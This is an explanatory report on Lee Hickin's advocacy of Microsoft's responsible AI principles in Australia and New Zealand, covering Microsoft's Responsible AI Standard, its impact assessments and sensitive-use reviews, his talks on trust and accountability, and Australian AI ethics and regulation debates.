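# Lee Hickin's advocacy of responsible AI principles at Microsoft in Australia and New Zealand

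## Who was Lee Hickin at Microsoft, and what rules was he promoting?

Lee Hickin is a technology executive who spent about 18 years at Microsoft. From 2018 he spoke for the company in Australia and New Zealand on responsible AI, the practice of building and using artificial intelligence under stated ethical principles, with internal rules and reviews to apply them. Microsoft adopted six such principles in 2018, then turned them into requirements for its product teams in a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Hickin presented these commitments to customers, officials and the public, and sat on government committees that dealt with AI. In March 2025 he left to run the National AI Centre, the Australian Government body that helps businesses adopt AI.

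### Posts and dates

Hickin joined Microsoft in 2005, after jobs at IBM, Tivoli and the security firm RSA. He worked in security and later on the Internet of Things (networked devices and sensors), and became commercial lead of that unit in January 2015. In October 2016 he moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to run its Internet of Things work across Asia Pacific from Singapore (Williams, *Microsoft exec jumps ship to AWS*, 2016). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, ends his first period at Microsoft in 2015. The 2016 date is more reliable because Williams reported the move as it happened, and because it fits better with the total of 18 years at Microsoft that iTnews gives in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*.

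Hickin returned to Microsoft in 2018 as national technology officer for Australia, succeeding chief technology officer James Kavanagh, according to techpartner.news' *Amazon Web Services' IoT lead Lee Hickin returns to Microsoft*. Most later sources call Hickin chief technology officer, and iTnews uses that title for the whole period from 2018 to 2023. He then became Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead for Asia. In March 2025 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, announced on LinkedIn that Hickin would direct the National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre* (2025). He still held the post in May 2026, when he introduced the centre's new website in *A new front door for AI in Australia* (2026).

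His exact role in Microsoft's responsible AI work is less clear, because sources describe it differently. RMIT University's interview *Trust & collaboration in a digital world* (2020) introduces him as chair of Microsoft's Australian Responsible AI Ethics Committee, which helped customers and governments with ethical questions about AI and data. Information Age, reporting his departure in 2025, describes him as head of a responsible AI office for Australia and New Zealand that audited machine-learning projects. According to IPAA ACT's speaker biography, *Lee Hickin*, he led the Asia region for Microsoft's global Responsible AI team after his years as chief technology officer.

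The biography fits the policy job he took in 2023. The other two descriptions may refer to one local group under two names or to two separate posts, and each comes from a single report. The difference matters because a committee that advises customers has much less power than an office that audits projects.

### The six principles

Microsoft's principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The 2022 Standard divides them into 17 goals. The fairness goals concern whether a system works equally well for different groups, how it affects who gets things like credit or jobs, and whether its output demeans people. The reliability and safety goals concern failures, repairs and monitoring. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness mostly refer teams to older company policies, including the one on accessibility.

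A diagram in the web edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* shows transparency and accountability as the foundation under the other four principles.

Microsoft sums up its transparency principle by saying that its AI systems "should be understandable", and it sets three goals under that principle. First, people who use a system's output to make decisions, and people affected by those decisions, should be able to interpret how the system behaves. Second, customers choosing whether to use a system should know its capabilities and limits. Third, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, or seeing or hearing realistic images, audio or video that one has produced. All three goals concern informing the people who use, encounter or are affected by Microsoft's products, and none obliges the company to publish its internal assessments of a system.

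Accountability means that people answer for what AI systems do. Microsoft's developer guidance, *Understand considerations for responsible AI*, places that responsibility on the people who trained and validated the models and defined the decision logic, however autonomous a system may look. They should work within a governance framework that holds the system to clear legal and ethical standards. The Standard's five accountability goals supply that framework: an impact assessment, extra oversight for systems that could do serious harm, evidence that the system solves its intended problem, data management, and human oversight and control.

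### How the company built its rules

In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), an advisory committee led by researchers. The principles followed in 2018, and in 2019 the company created the Office of Responsible AI to write company-wide rules and oversee their use. These dates come from Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, an interview with Natasha Crampton, who leads the office. Crampton had been Aether's lead lawyer, and before that she spent seven years in Microsoft's Australian and New Zealand business, according to ChIPs Network's *Natasha Crampton*.

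Microsoft began using the first version of the Standard internally in autumn 2019. A group of researchers, engineers and policy staff spent a year on the second, which Microsoft (2022) published that June with an explanation of what had influenced it. One influence was an outside academic study from March 2020, which reported that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release testing had not covered enough variety of speech, so it hired a sociolinguist and began collecting broader data. It then wrote this approach into the Standard.

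Microsoft has since updated Version 2 of the Standard, adding requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025, and then rebuilt the whole document, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The Standard that applies in 2026 has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. In the developer chapter, core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, while "scenario" requirements apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents that carry out tasks for a user.

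During Hickin's time at the company, version 1 applied until June 2022 and version 2 after that. Version 2 contains the rules he was promoting in his last years there.

### From a principle to a release

Suppose a Microsoft team in 2023 wants to build software that scores loan applications for banks.

Each principle, such as accountability, is divided into goals, the outcomes the team must secure, and each goal into requirements, the steps for getting there. The first accountability goal in the Standard Microsoft (2022) released calls for an impact assessment of every AI system. The team completes the assessment early, usually while it is still defining the product, and must have its reviewers' approval before development starts. It must revise the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

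The assessment is a long form. In the template that Microsoft (2022) made public, the team describes each intended use and explains how the system would solve the problem at hand. It lists the people affected, with the possible benefits and harms for each. For the loan software, that means applicants as well as banks. The team also records:

- known limitations, and uses for which nobody designed or tested the system
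- what would happen to each affected person if the system failed, or if someone misused it
- how much control people keep, on a scale from troubleshooting after an alert to approving every output
- what data the system needs, and first ideas for reducing the harms.

The same form contains the test for a sensitive use, Microsoft's label for applications that need closer review. Any one of three triggers is enough:

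- **Legal position or life opportunities.** The system could affect a person's legal status or rights, or access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare.
- **Injury.** It could cause someone significant physical or psychological injury.
- **Human rights.** It could restrict or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights.

A possible effect is enough to meet a trigger, whether it comes from proper use or misuse. The loan software meets the first trigger because it can affect access to credit, so the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any further requirements from the review.

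Such a review can end in a refusal. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted to use real-time facial recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras on patrol, calling that use premature, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The process therefore covered police work, which is relevant to the New South Wales Police system that Hickin praised. In other cases, Microsoft sets conditions. For Custom Neural Voice, a service that imitates a real person's voice, it restricted which customers could have access, defined the acceptable uses and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part.

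Alongside the review, the team works through the other goals. Two of them show how specific the requirements get.

*Human oversight and control* is an accountability goal that applies to every AI system. The team names the people who will operate and oversee the system, and designs it so that they understand what it is for, how to use it, how to interpret its behaviour, and when and how to override it. These people must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The team tests whether they can do all this in realistic conditions, using a version close to release. Where Microsoft does not control the part of the product that people see, as may happen when a customer builds on its cloud services, it need only give guidance to whoever does.

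*System intelligibility for decision making* is a transparency goal that applies when a system's output informs decisions by or about people. The team must identify who will use the output to make decisions (here, the loan officers) and who will be subject to them (the applicants). It must design the system to help both groups understand its purpose and interpret its behaviour, and choose a way to measure whether they can.

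For both goals, the team sets "Responsible Release Criteria", the results the system should achieve before release, and documents how the system performs against them. If it falls short, the team consults the reviewers named in the impact assessment, and also the Office of Responsible AI if the use is sensitive. Together they plan how to manage the gap until the team can close it. Neither goal requires the team to close the gap before release, so a good deal depends on the reviewers' judgement.

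Release reviews have since grown into a large operation. Staff now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and an automated process directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its 2026 report.

### The four NIST functions

By the time Hickin held the Asia post, Microsoft was also describing its practice in terms taken from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Hickin's slides *Responsible AI at Microsoft* (2024) opened with an argument about trust and used these functions to organise the company's work on generative AI.

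| Function | What it involves | What Hickin listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibilities and set requirements | Roles, documented processes, a culture of risk management |
| Map | Identify risks and decide which matter most | Impact assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), privacy and security reviews |
| Measure | Find out how common those risks are and how well the safeguards work | Metrics for testing, analysis of the results |
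| Manage | Reduce the risks | User agency, transparency, human review and oversight, ongoing monitoring |

Microsoft maps, measures and manages risks before release, and again afterwards as it learns how people use a product. Governing sets the rules for all three functions. The framework keeps the impact assessment and the sensitive-use test, so it reorganises Microsoft's procedure more than it replaces it.

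On this subject Hickin was presenting company material, not an arrangement of his own. Charles Verdon, a colleague in Microsoft's Asia business, gave a talk with the same title, and his slides, *Responsible AI at Microsoft*, sort nearly the same items under the same four headings.

### Who checks, and what Microsoft publishes

Most of the checking happens inside the company. Product groups have "responsible AI champions", who advise their colleagues and review impact assessments, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. Division leads and corporate vice presidents rank above them. The Office of Responsible AI handles sensitive uses. A Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a committee of the board.

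Microsoft's AI work also receives some outside scrutiny. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) notes that the company holds certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Outside firms and government institutes also test some of its models and systems. Certification covers how an organisation manages AI and testing covers how a product behaves, but neither lets the public see how Microsoft decided a particular case.

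Microsoft has published version 2 of the Standard, the impact assessment template, and "Transparency Notes" for customers on what a service can and cannot do. It has also issued three annual transparency reports, the latest on 1 September 2026. According to that report, the sensitive-use team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30 per cent of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, about 21 per cent were in healthcare and life sciences and 10 per cent in financial services. The breakdown does not include figures for law enforcement or for how many proposals Microsoft refused.

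## What did Hickin say about trust, transparency and accountability?

While at Microsoft, Hickin talked about responsible AI to university audiences, business groups, start-up founders and policy forums. He talked most often about trust. He said less about transparency and accountability, which he usually presented as good practice without saying who would enforce them. The main exception was in June 2024, when he presented Microsoft's proposals for international rules on the most capable AI models.

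### AI as an aid to human judgement

Hickin gave one of his early interviews to *AI in Education*, a podcast he later co-hosted, according to his profile at the Australian research firm ADAPT. In *AI in Australia with guest Lee Hickin, Microsoft Australia NTO*, he discussed work in the Northern Territory, including a project to count fish in Darwin Harbour and work in Kakadu National Park. According to the episode notes, he thought these projects succeeded because they combined technology with good professional judgement. Nearly half the conversation was about responsible AI. The undated episode is probably from between 2018, when he became national technology officer, and August 2020, when he was already co-hosting.

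Hickin made a similar point about work when he spoke to RMIT in May 2020, after a webinar on the workforce during the pandemic. He said that most people would prefer robotic systems that help them, and that the value of the technology was "to augment, but not to replace". He compared AI to the wheel and the spear, and suggested that earlier leaps in industrialisation may have removed five opportunities but created 15 more.

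He gave no source for that ratio. He was describing what people would prefer, and did not commit Microsoft to any limit on what its products automate. He based part of his case for human workers on the AI of the time, saying that a small child can recognise cats after seeing a few pictures, while a machine-learning model would need thousands. That contrast is weaker now, because current general-purpose models can often identify a new kind of object from a few examples.

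Hickin made his most concrete early remarks on trust in the same interview. Governments were using data to track and manage COVID-19, and he said he was doing a lot of work to keep trust "front and centre" in their responses. People had concerns about the data and the systems that analysed it. He also wanted to understand how Indigenous, remote and city communities used the technology, and whether it compromised their basic expectations of privacy. He did not name a safeguard that would address these concerns.

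On 26 August 2020, Hickin and his co-host Dan Bowen released *Responsible AI*, an episode of their podcast. They discussed fairness, security, inclusiveness and transparency, and argued that the people who create AI systems and the people who use them must both be accountable. Hickin returned to that division of responsibility in his 2024 slides.

### Access, data and leadership

In a livestream for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank, Hickin said he took "a personal responsibility" for ensuring that Microsoft's AI work followed an ethical and principled framework. Underneath that framework he put "democratisation", meaning making AI available to everyone through tools that do not require a data scientist or expensive computers. CEDA's *The greatest value of AI lies in areas of society with greatest need* is undated, but his job title places the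 event between 2018 and 2023.

Wider access can spread the benefits of AI and suits a company that sells AI tools, but it does not make a system fairer or safer. Users without technical training may be less able to notice when a system is wrong, so wider access increases the need for checks.

Hickin said one reason systems go wrong is that the data behind them is often old and carries the biases of the period when it was collected. He called "data drifting" the biggest current issue, meaning that a system's outputs change as it learns from new data. The term usually has a broader meaning, which is that the data a system receives in use comes to differ from its training data. A model that predicts hospital demand from pre-pandemic records could fail in 2020 even if nobody had changed it. In both cases, a check before release is not enough, because a system that passed may later become unreliable.

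He also named restrictions on data sharing as one of the greatest limits on AI. At the same event, Michelle Perugini, chief executive of the health AI company Presagen, said developers need diverse data to build a system that works for many populations. But she said health data raises questions of privacy and ownership, and its owners may not want to share it. Hickin's call for more sharing therefore conflicts to some extent with the privacy expectations he had raised with RMIT.

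A second speaker, Sean Gallagher of Swinburne University, was less reassuring than Hickin about jobs. Gallagher argued that AI could displace any routine and predictable task, even sophisticated ones such as cancer diagnosis. He cited modelling that AI would affect 22 per cent of Australian jobs within five years. That figure includes jobs that change as well as jobs that disappear, so it is compatible with Hickin's view that AI mainly augments work, though that view was still open to debate.

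Hickin's most practical suggestion to CEDA was about education. Investment in AI skills tends to go to scientists and analysts, but he saw a large opportunity in teaching boards, ministers and service workers what AI can do and where its ethical limits lie. These people decide whether to buy a system and how to use it, so their understanding matters for accountability.

### Advice to companies

Hickin gave his fullest advice on ethics in *4 ways startups can use AI to make a real social impact*, an undated article that Startup Daily published in partnership with Microsoft. It introduces him as country lead for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and Information Age describes his role similarly.

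Hickin told founders to ask first whether they needed AI, then to talk to the people their product would affect and design for the user who would find the technology hardest to use. He also wanted them to build a team that could answer difficult questions about impact, transparency, security, privacy and inclusion. The article's summary of his advice adds that founders should seek outside opinions, even ones that might change the product, and treat responsible AI, which it calls a "licence to operate", as a continuing process.

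No authority issues or withdraws this licence, although the phrase suggests that a company could lose its permission to trade. In practice, the company would lose customers or damage its reputation, and only if outsiders learned that something had gone wrong. Hickin did not say which answers a company should publish, or what should happen if it could not give them.

He also said in this article that AI is simply a tool that can do good or harm depending on how people use it. That is true of many AI services, but this view places most of the responsibility on the user. Microsoft's own rules are stricter because they require developers to consider misuse before releasing a system.

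In a later interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Microsoft’s Lee Hickin on digital resilience beyond cybersecurity*, Hickin warned that companies might rush into new technology without the necessary people and processes, and admitted that this was an awkward thing for Microsoft's technologist to say. He compared the work to building a house, with security, networking and staff training as the foundations. He also said that employees had to feel safe to speak up and needed some way of acting on what they raised. He was discussing innovation and business resilience, but the same conditions would help staff report a faulty or harmful AI system.

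Hickin also gave an interview for Global AI Podcast's *AI with Responsibility* while he was chief technology officer. The interview was about whether business leaders champion AI ethics or leave the principles to their data scientists.

### Guardrails and flexibility

After Hickin moved to the Asia policy post, more of his audiences were interested in regulation. At a 2024 roundtable hosted by the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, he called for "guardrails to protect society" and enough flexibility to deal with global problems, according to a single report by Information Age.

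Almost anyone in the debate over AI law could accept that position, since supporters of binding rules could stress the guardrails and opponents the flexibility. When Information Age asked Hickin in March 2025 whether he supported the Australian Government's proposal for mandatory guardrails, he declined to comment. He was about to join the department responsible for that policy, which may explain why.

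In June 2024, Hickin also spoke publicly about generative AI with the law professor Jeannie Marie Paterson and Anna Jaffe, who led regulatory affairs and ethics at the software company Atlassian, according to Melbourne Law School's *Demystifying Generative AI* (2024). He made his most detailed statement on regulation at a forum in Yokohama on 30 June.

### The argument of the 2024 slides

The Yokohama forum brought together AI researchers, policymakers and members of the public. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent computer scientists who have warned about the risks of advanced AI, spoke in the morning. Hickin spoke by video link in the afternoon, in a session on aligning AI with society's values, according to *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), an announcement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, a co-sponsor. Another 2024 announcement with the same title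 listed Natasha Crampton of the Office of Responsible AI as Microsoft's speaker, so Hickin probably took her place.

His slides for the talk, *Responsible AI at Microsoft*, consist mostly of headings and diagrams. OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), the forum's Japanese page, also lists a recording, so the slides are an outline of what he said. Their opening argument runs roughly as follows:

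1. People cannot get the value of AI unless they trust it.
2. Many people are worried, so developers and sellers of AI cannot take trust for granted.
3. Assurance mechanisms, such as independent reviews or certification, would make people more willing to trust AI.
4. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, share responsibility for making AI safe, secure and trustworthy.

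One of Hickin's diagrams gives a technical example of the fourth point. The customer decides what its application is for, and the application adds instructions and relevant information to a user's prompt. Microsoft supplies a content filter that checks the expanded prompt before it reaches the model, then checks the model's response before the application shows it to the user.

It makes sense for the developer and the deployer to share responsibility because neither controls the whole system. But the slides do not list which duties belong to each, so each could blame the other after a failure. For example, a filter for harmful content cannot detect whether a bank is using a model to reject loan applicants unfairly, and someone has to be responsible for that decision.

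### Proposals for international rules

The last part of the talk was about global governance. Hickin cited international bodies as precedents, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He set out three goals, each with actions that were under way or that Microsoft proposed.

| Goal | Actions |
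|---|---|
| Inclusive progress | Invest in access to infrastructure and models; improve AI skills; promote AI for good |
| Regulatory interoperability (national rules that work together) | Define global principles and codes of conduct; support consistent use of common standards; set up a process for continuing collaboration |
| Governance of globally significant risks | Develop safety and security standards through AI safety institutes and partners; require notification when developers build highly capable models, with governments sharing information; license compute providers |

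The last two actions in the table would create legal duties. The first would require developers to give notice that they are building a highly capable model, and would let governments share information under an international agreement. The slides do not define "highly capable" or say who would receive the notice.

The second concerns compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training and running AI. To hold a licence, a provider would have to verify that its infrastructure was secure and that developers using it followed the agreed standards. Microsoft is a large compute provider, so the proposal would burden the company. It would also give Microsoft and its main cloud competitors a role in policing other developers, and smaller providers might struggle to meet the cost.

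Hickin was explaining Microsoft's positions to a new audience, and there is no sign that he devised them. His slides ended by promoting *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, a Microsoft book. According to Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), Microsoft had already supported global AI governance at a United Nations internet forum in 2023, citing the civil aviation and climate bodies as possible models.

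### What the trust survey can support

Hickin supported the opening argument with two results from *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 global survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues for the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia. In the survey, 73 per cent of people were concerned about AI's potential risks, and 75 per cent would be more willing to trust AI if assurance mechanisms supported its ethical and responsible use.

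The first figure does not show that worried people avoid AI. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still use it because it saves time or because an employer requires it. In 2026, as head of the National AI Centre, Hickin was still discussing the link between trust and adoption in an Australian Industry Group podcast about the gap between widespread use of AI tools and slower change in how businesses work. If use is already widespread while many organisations remain cautious, trust cannot be strictly necessary for using AI, though it may still affect how much a business relies on AI for important work.

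The 75 per cent figure is based on how respondents said they would react to assurance in general, not on how they behave when a particular system has passed a particular review. "More willing" also covers a wide range, from people who would become confident to those who would only become less suspicious.

Even if assurance raises trust, it may not make AI safer. Suppose two banks use loan-scoring software, and both tell applicants that an independent reviewer has approved it. One reviewer tested the software on thousands of past applications and made the bank correct its errors. The other read the bank's policy documents. Applicants who see only the approval may trust both banks equally. To find out whether assurance makes AI safer, researchers would need to compare the errors and harms in systems that have had different kinds of review.

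People can also trust a system too much, which is the danger the Standard's rule on automation bias addresses. Hickin's first step is therefore sound only if it refers to justified trust, because a person who trusts an unreliable system may be worse off for using it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Two groups at the University of New South Wales raised this problem with the Australian Government in July 2023. The Allens Hub, which studies technology and law, and the business school's Regulatory Laboratory were responding to a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Industry re safe and responsible AI* (2023) proposed that policy should aim to ensure "trustworthiness" instead of seeking "trust". It also proposed law reforms, supported the development of standards, and called for guidelines on how governments buy AI.

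Trust is an attitude people hold, while trustworthiness depends on how a system and the organisation behind it perform. Advertising can raise trust without changing the product, and people may distrust a reliable system because they have had bad experiences with others. Policymakers who aim for trust could count a successful publicity campaign as progress. To aim for trustworthiness, they need evidence about performance and have to accept that people are sometimes right to refuse a system.

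Hickin's statements answer part of this objection. He told founders to act on their ethical standards as well as announce them, and he warned about biased data. The 2024 slides listed testing, red teaming and ongoing monitoring, which can all improve a system whether or not the public hears about them. He also encouraged people to learn some coding, partly so they would understand what code cannot do, which would help them judge a system for themselves.

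He did not explain how outsiders could confirm that a company had done this work. Transparency would be the obvious way, but he gave it much less attention than trust. He mentioned it to founders as one of several subjects a team should be able to answer questions about. The slides list it among ways to manage risk and later include a page on Microsoft's annual transparency report. That report gives the public some information about the company's practices, but Microsoft chooses what to include.

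Hickin discussed accountability more often, usually as responsibility. At CEDA he spoke of his personal responsibility, and in Yokohama he spoke of shared responsibility. He did not on either occasion identify a person or body that could demand an explanation from Microsoft, or a remedy for anyone harmed by an AI system.

Only the proposals on notification and licensing set duties that an outsider could check. A government could find out whether a developer had given notice of a new model, or whether a compute provider held a licence. But both proposals covered the most powerful models and the infrastructure behind them. They would not have required a bank, hospital or police force to disclose how it used an ordinary AI product, or given the people affected a right to see Microsoft's assessment of that product.

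## How did Hickin and Microsoft take part in government work on AI ethics?

Australia wrote its first national principles for AI in 2019, a year after Microsoft adopted its own. In April the government released a discussion paper by Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. The consultation notice, the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework*, opened by arguing that Australia needed citizens to trust AI in order to benefit from it, and that aligning AI with ethical values was one way to earn that trust. Hickin later made a similar argument. The government received more than 130 submissions and held roundtables, according to InnovationAus. On 7 November it published eight voluntary principles.

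### Eight principles beside Microsoft's six

Five of the eight Australian principles have nearly the same names as Microsoft's: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's sixth principle, inclusiveness, falls under the Australian definition of fairness, which covers inclusive and accessible systems. The other three Australian principles have no direct counterpart at Microsoft.

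One principle is human, societal and environmental wellbeing, under which organisations should account for their effects on the world outside them. Another is human-centred values, meaning respect for human rights, diversity and people's autonomy. Microsoft's sensitive-use test requires a closer review when there is a possible threat to human rights.

The third, contestability, is the most important addition. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) defines it as a timely process for challenging the use or outcome of an AI system that significantly affects a person, community, group or environment. The process requires that people have enough access to the information available to the algorithm and the inferences it drew. Decisions that significantly affect someone's rights should also have effective oversight, with appropriate use of human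 judgement. What counts as a significant impact depends on the context.

In the earlier example of loan-scoring software, Microsoft's Standard requires the development team to help a rejected applicant understand how the system behaves, but the applicant may still have no way to dispute the refusal. The Australian principle calls for a way to challenge such decisions, but none of the 17 goals in Microsoft's Standard is about this. One likely reason is that the bank makes the lending decision and Microsoft only supplies the software, though the Standard could still have required teams to build products that allow a challenge.

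Australia's accountability principle also goes further than Microsoft's. Under the Australian principle, systems that significantly affect someone's rights should be open to external review, and the organisation should give independent oversight bodies accurate and complete information. Microsoft's rules rely mainly on internal reviewers.

### What the pilot companies learned

Microsoft signed up to test the principles, along with the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra and the software firm Flamingo AI. The aim was to see whether the principles brought practical benefits and could "translate into real world solutions", according to the Australian Government's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*. The announcement quoted executives from NAB and Telstra but nobody from Microsoft.

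Commonwealth Bank applied the principles while designing Bill Sense, a feature of its banking app, according to a repost of ZDNet's *Australia's digital minister avoiding legislating AI ethics and will remain voluntary framework*. Telstra tested them on two of its AI systems and wrote a case study, according to IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*.

It is less clear what Microsoft tested. At a CEDA event in 2021, its Australian corporate affairs director, Belinda Dennett, described internal governance, training and rules for employees. ZDNet reported these as Microsoft's way of adopting the framework, but Dennett did not connect the framework to a particular product. Microsoft was already developing its own rules when the Australian principles appeared, so much of what she described did not come from them.

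CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021), which draws on the government's findings, gives the best account of the pilot's lessons. Companies that bought AI recognised that they could not outsource their responsibility for its ethics, so they needed the vendor to tell them how the model made decisions, what data had trained it and where it was likely to fail. Developers, for their part, could not control how customers used a system after buying it.

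Microsoft is usually the developer in that situation. The pilot participants suggested that the developer and buyer both consider redesigning any system that did not suit the buyer's purpose.

Companies also needed to train staff and include AI in their existing risk assessments. Fairness was especially hard to measure. A lender could test whether its software approves equal shares of two groups or whether it makes equally few mistakes about each, and the same software can pass one test and fail the other. The fairness principle does not specify which test to use.

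CEDA held workshops with its member organisations in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broadly similar difficulties to those in the pilot. In CEDA's *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), 88 per cent of participants rated trust and consumer confidence in AI a high or very high priority for the future, but only 12 per cent called it a current one. The participants were CEDA members and other invited stakeholders, so the figures may not represent Australian business as a whole. Google and IBM supported the research.

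Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, had predicted at the launch that the principles would change little. He called them a PR exercise full of "glittering generalities", InnovationAus reported, and said no company would admit to harming society.

The pilot partly supports his criticism. Commonwealth Bank's chief decision scientist told ZDNet that the principles fitted neatly with controls the bank already had, which suggests that the bank had to change little to follow them. The difficulty of measuring fairness also supports his complaint about undefined terms. But his criticism applies less well to contestability, because anyone can check whether a bank has a process for disputing an automated refusal, even if the government never required one.

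### Hickin's government roles

Hickin was Microsoft Australia's national technology officer when the pilot began, but the accounts of it do not mention him. His documented government work is mostly advisory.

When Ed Husic announced Hickin's appointment to the National AI Centre in 2025, he credited Hickin with contributing to Australia's AI Action Plan, Singapore's AI Verify committee and a New South Wales committee on AI, according to Startup Daily. The Action Plan was the federal government's 2021 strategy for developing and adopting AI. Information Age's *Gov taps Microsoft's policy chief to lead National AI Centre* mentions only his "support" in developing it, so it is uncertain whether he held a formal position. AI Verify is a framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems against ethical principles. The National AI Centre describes Hickin as a former member of the AI Verify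 board.

Startup Daily also reports that Hickin helped the National AI Centre draw up an AI safety standard before he joined the centre. This was probably the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, which sets out ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI. If so, he contributed while he was Microsoft's policy lead for Asia. As the centre's director, he was later responsible for helping businesses apply the standard.

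None of these accounts records a proposal Hickin made, a passage he wrote or a disagreement he had with other members. Husic's praise shows that the government valued Hickin's involvement, but a minister announcing an appointment has good reason to praise the appointee.

In its biography of Hickin, IPAA ACT calls him an "independent contributor" to governments during his time in industry, but does not explain how he kept that role separate from his job at Microsoft, which sold AI services to many of the organisations the guidance addressed. He may well have given his own opinions, and governments have good reason to consult people who build the technology. Judging how much Microsoft's interests shaped the result would require the minutes or drafts.

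### Microsoft's position on regulation

Between 2023 and 2024 the Australian Government moved towards binding rules on AI. It consulted on "safe and responsible AI" from June to August 2023. In the *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, it committed to considering mandatory guardrails and to developing a voluntary safety standard with industry in the meantime.

In September 2024 the Australian government released the voluntary standard along with the industry department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI and ten guardrails for developing and deploying it. Under the paper's legal options, the government could adapt existing laws, pass framework legislation or create an Australian AI Act (Conventus Law, 2024).

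In public statements from these years and earlier, Microsoft supported some regulation but did not make clear how much it wanted for ordinary AI products in Australia. At the 2021 CEDA event, Dennett said companies had limited time to build a social licence for AI. She asked governments to lower barriers to adoption and provide an "enabling regulatory environment", according to InnovationAus. In a later InnovationAus article, *Microsoft's warning against sovereign data and tech capability*, she named AI, privacy and cybersecurity as policy areas that carried some risk for Microsoft's business, and said the company had developed internal standards in response.

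Microsoft goes further in its global policy material, writing that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone". Its five-point plan called for compulsory safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure and for a wider legal framework, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft unveils blueprint for responsible AI governance in India*. Hickin's proposals in Yokohama for notification and licensing fit this approach.

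In a 2024 submission to a competition inquiry, Microsoft advised Australia to watch how regulation of digital markets worked overseas and then choose the best of it. None of these statements amounts to a position on the ten mandatory guardrails.

Industry groups took positions on the guardrails. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation that remained flexible enough for innovation. According to Information Age, the Business Council of Australia wanted the government to avoid rules that could hold back productivity. Neither position is evidence of what Microsoft or Hickin thought.

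### The dispute over voluntary and binding rules

Jane Hume, the federal minister for the digital economy in 2021, argued for voluntary principles at the event where Dennett spoke. She said that privacy and consumer laws already applied to companies that used AI, and that regulators already enforced those laws. She was reluctant to write new rules before the government could see a use for them, and preferred a code that industry had helped to write. She also said that nothing in the eight principles was "particularly onerous". She meant this to encourage companies, but it comes close to Shetler's criticism.

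The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued in *Regulating AI* that governments should regulate outcomes where possible, because rules for a specific technology can date quickly. It also argued that they should compare AI with the realistic alternative. For example, loan software that makes some unfair decisions might still be better than loan officers who make more of them.

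NAB, which had taken part in the pilot, favoured harmonising existing legislation, according to HSF Kramer (2023). NAB thought privacy law and financial services regulation could deal with new AI risks in those areas. Many others who made submissions to the 2023 consultation considered the existing law inadequate.

Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, wanted regulation to mandate responsible AI and ban unacceptably risky uses. It also proposed exemplary damages, meant to punish as well as compensate, for people harmed by government systems. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* opposed both voluntary rules and co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work. In 2024 a Senate inquiry recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk'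 uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), ACCAN, a consumer group for communications users, supported mandatory rules that apply before harm occurs. General laws on discrimination or consumer protection usually apply afterwards, and often depend on somebody noticing the harm and complaining.

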